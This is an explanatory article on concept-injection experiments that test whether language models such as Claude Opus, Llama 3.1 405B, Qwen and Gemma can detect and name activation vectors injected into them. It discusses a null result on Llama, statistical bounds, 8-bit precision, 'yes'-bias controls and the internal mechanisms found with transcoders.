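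Adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so it isn't surprising that a model can name the concept. The "yes" is harder to explain, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea that a concept has been injected.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. That dependence can't run through text the model has already written. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just put the state into words. He doesn't show directly that the model meets this last condition, but offers its answers to the yes-or-no question as indirect evidence.

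In practice another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the answer

- affirmed that there was an injected thought,
- named the concept or something close to it,
- affirmed the injection before naming the concept, and
- was coherent.

The third rule excludes answers that the model could have worked out by reading its own text. In one example, after an injection of "amphitheaters" at a late layer, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and then changed its answer.

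### About 20% at the best setting

For each combination of model, layer and strength, Lindsey ran 50 trials with concepts drawn at random from a list of 50 words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at their best settings. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. Ten successes in 50 trials give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results tends to overstate the rate. But the success rate was 18% in another 50 trials with a reworded prompt, so the original figure is unlikely to be a fluke.

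The reworded prompt also served as a control. It invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so the model didn't need to say "yes" as an excuse to mention the injected word. In other controls:

- With nothing injected, the released Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials.
- Injection did not increase "yes" answers to 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.
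- Random vectors worked only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then on just 9 of 100 trials. The concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4.

Models that had not been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often claimed an injection when there wasn't one, and none of them beat chance. Lindsey also warns that we can check only whether Claude detects the injected thought and names it correctly. When Claude adds that the thought feels intrusive, it may be making that up.

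### No successes in 400 trials

The null result comes from an independent researcher who rented eight data-centre GPUs and ran an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B. They chose it as the closest open match to Opus in size and post-training, although Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Opus. They injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, the same relative depth as in Opus 4.1. They tested each concept at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt, running 20 trials per combination, or 400 in total.

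None of the 400 met all four scoring rules, and none of 80 control trials produced a false claim. The researcher then tried layers 70, 90 and 100 and a finer range of strengths, again without success. At low strengths Llama wrote coherent answers that didn't mention the concept. At high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense, such as the word "caps" dozens of times in a row. No strength in between gave a coherent answer that also reported the injection.

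The researcher tentatively concluded that the effect comes from Anthropic's own post-training, applied to its largest models. They also listed reasons the null result might be wrong. The 8-bit version may behave differently, and their injection software may differ from Anthropic's. The two concepts may be hard for Llama. Llama may also register the injection internally without reporting it.

### Three ways to count zero

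If every trial has the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of $N$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/N}$$

The bound depends heavily on what counts as a trial:

| What is counted | Result | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, treated as alike | 0 of 400 | 0.75% |
| One concept at one strength with one prompt | 0 of 20 | 14% |
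| Concepts that work at all | 0 of 2 | 78% |

The first bound is too strict for a comparison with Claude because it includes trials at a strength that makes Llama produce nonsense, while the 20% for Opus describes only its best setting. The second bound is fairer. If either concept had a 20% success rate at one of these settings, 20 failures in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. So the experiment is evidence against a 20% success rate for these two concepts at the layer and strengths tested.

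Testing two concepts shows much less about other concepts. Even after a million trials on each of the two, the model might still detect most others, because detection rates vary by concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found rates in Gemma 3 27B from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments". Of the 500 concepts it tested, 258 had a rate below 32%, so two concepts picked at random would both come from this group about 27% of the time.

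The third bound would fall below 20% only if at least 14 concepts failed. Spreading the same 400 trials over 50 concepts would have been far more informative for little extra work. It would also have matched the original experiment better, because neither "love" nor "all caps" is among the 50 words used to get Claude's 20% result. "All caps" is the opening example in Lindsey's paper.

### The same model at an earlier layer

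Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. When they injected concepts at layer 30, Llama claimed to detect an injection in 31.7% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. It never falsely claimed to detect one in 50 control trials. The detection rate fell to 4.3% at layer 70, and at layer 80 Llama named the right concept in 0.7% of coherent answers.

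The null result comes from layers 70 to 100, where these figures imply very few successes. At a success rate of 0.7%, all 400 trials would fail about 6% of the time, or about 25% of the time if only 200 of the answers were coherent. The best layer evidently differs between models, though copying the best relative depth from Claude was a sensible first guess. Qwen3-235B also detected injections most often at layer 30, in 53.9% of coherent answers.

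Llama's 12.9% can't be compared directly with Claude's 20% because Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers, which Lindsey counted as failures. If half of Llama's answers at that layer were incoherent, its rate over all trials would be about 6.5%. Their judge also accepted loosely related concepts, and they kept only strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer.

They also found that a model can detect an injection without correctly naming the injected concept. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. In another test on Qwen, they stopped injecting just before the model began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at the later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Much of the correct naming therefore seems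 to come from the vector still influencing the output while the model answers. Lindsey's scoring rules count "yes, apple" after an injection of "bread" as a failure, even though the model has detected something.

### Eight-bit precision

Llama 3.1 405B is too large to run at 16 bits on eight GPUs, so the independent researcher ran it at 8 bits. The usual 8-bit floating-point format keeps three binary digits of each number's fraction, so rounding errors are typically 2.6% and can reach about 6%. In BF16, the common 16-bit format for language models, they are at most 0.4%.

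When a layer multiplies 8-bit floating-point weights by 8-bit floating-point activations, each product has an error of about 3.7% ($2.6\%\times\sqrt2$). If the errors are independent, the sum of thousands of these products has about the same relative error, unless the products largely cancel. Massive activations do less harm than they would with evenly spaced 8-bit integers, because floating-point steps are smaller for smaller numbers. A value keeps its relative precision unless it is tens of thousands of times smaller than the largest value in its group.

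An injection strong enough to change what Llama writes is much larger than a 4% disturbance. The disturbance also resembles a random vector, and random vectors had to be unusually long to affect Claude's answers. The 8-bit model was coherent at low strengths, made no false claims, and wrote about the injected concept at high strengths, so the vector clearly affected the model's output. Precision therefore looks like a less likely cause than the choice of layer, but errors carried forward through 126 layers could still obscure a faint signal.

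A direct test on a smaller model would need only one GPU. Gemma 3 27B takes about 54 GB at 16 bits, so it would fit on an 80 GB card. An experimenter could run it at both precisions with the same vectors and compare the hidden states and detection rates.

### A push towards "yes"

An open model may also show signs of detection that its answer doesn't reflect. In December 2025 Theia Vogel reported that injecting a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B made "yes" more likely even when the model went on to deny the injection. The size of the shift depended largely on how she framed the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026), a follow-up with three colleagues, injected the concept only during the first turn of the conversation, so the model had to rely on stored keys and values when questioned later. The signal was clear in the middle layers and faded towards the last one. Two larger models showed the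 same pattern. Adding an accurate explanation of how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

Victor Godet had objected in November that such shifts need not involve detection, because injection may push a model towards "yes" on any question it would normally answer "no". He found a similar shift in Mistral-22B for the question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

Counting the written answers to control questions can miss this bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of "yes" are normally −6 for the injection question and −12 for the control question about a sum, and that any injection adds 4 to both. The probability of "yes" rises from 0.25% to 12% on the injection question, but only from 0.0006% to 0.03% on the sum. An experimenter who looks only at the answers will see an effect only on the injection question, even though the log-odds rose equally on both.

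Lederman and Mahowald therefore compared the probabilities directly. In both of their models, injection raised the probability of "yes" relative to "no" on the injection question, but mostly lowered it on ordinary questions whose answer is no. This is good evidence against a uniform push toward "yes" in those two models. The results were worse on questions that resembled the injection prompt. At one of the best settings, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than it made either of these false claims, so some of the effect remains.

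At many layers, though, a model that had received an injection was just as likely to claim that another model had received one, which it had no way of knowing. In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers treated the layers without this problem as evidence that the models have direct access to their own states. They lost confidence in that reading when longer prompts about the model itself also lowered detection, since the difference at those layers may have come from prompt length.

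Another way to test whether a vector simply pushes the model towards "yes" is to reverse it. If the difference between two concepts worked that way, the opposite vector should push the model away from "yes". In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found that both directions triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, which a single "yes" direction can't explain. A third approach is to avoid the word "yes". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tells the model to begin with 1 if it believes there was no injection and 2 if it believes there was. Godet himself later found above-chance detection in a task without a yes-or-no answer.

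### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues also used transcoders for Gemma 3 27B to look for the components responsible. In their account, latents in the later layers, called gates, normally push the answer towards "no". An injection activates many latents in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on largely the same gates.

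They reset the top-ranked gates to their no-injection values while an injection was present, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also set the gates to their injection values when there was no injection, and Gemma claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The evidence for the carriers is more diffuse, since there are hundreds of thousands of them and no small group made much difference to detection.

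The gates' response to injection was much weaker in Gemma before post-training. The team compared checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B to find out which stage of training matters. After training on example answers, the model claimed detection 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, it claimed detection 9.8 points more often with an injection than without one. DPO is a standard method, so a basic form of the effect doesn't require anything unique to Anthropic. But OLMo both detected and named the concept on only 3.5% of trials, so Anthropic's training could still explain why Claude does much better.

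Post-training may also hide part of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a low strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and detection with correct naming from 4.6% to 24.1%. False claims also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. The gates still worked in this altered model, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism. Llama may have a similar hidden ability that the 400 trials couldn't reveal.

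Lindsey co-wrote Macar and colleagues' paper, so it isn't a fully independent check on his result, but its models and code are public, so others can repeat it. A model doesn't have to be large to learn the task. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to report injections, and it correctly identified a concept it had not seen in training. Because the model was explicitly trained for the task, its success doesn't show how the ability would arise without such training.

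### What Llama can say about Claude

A null result is weak evidence if the experiment was unlikely to detect the effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Llama has the ability, and the experiment would detect it 95% of the time. A null result should lower their estimate to about 5%. If the wrong layer and an unlucky choice of concepts reduce the chance of detection to 30%, a null result should lower their estimate only to 41%.

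The experimenter can estimate this chance with a positive control. Before testing Llama, they could run the same code on Gemma at layer 37 and strength 4, where Macar and colleagues found a detection rate of about 39%. If they find no detection there, the software or the scoring is probably at fault.

Even a very strong null result on Llama wouldn't refute Lindsey's result, because he claims only that some Claude models have this ability. It would refute the broader claim that any sufficiently large model acquires the ability through post-training. It wouldn't explain why the results differ between Llama and Claude, since size, training data, post-training, injection software and precision may all differ. Comparisons such as the one between OLMo's checkpoints are better for finding the cause, because they vary the training stage while keeping architecture and size fixed.

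Positive results in open models don't confirm the Claude result either, especially since open and closed models agree only moderately even on which sentences affect their answers. But such results make it more plausible and suggest which further controls it needs. Lindsey's 20 control questions have nothing to do with injection, whereas Llama and Qwen gave their most misleading answers to questions that closely resembled the real test question. A harder test would be to inject a concept into Claude and ask it whether another model has received an injection, which only Anthropic can do.
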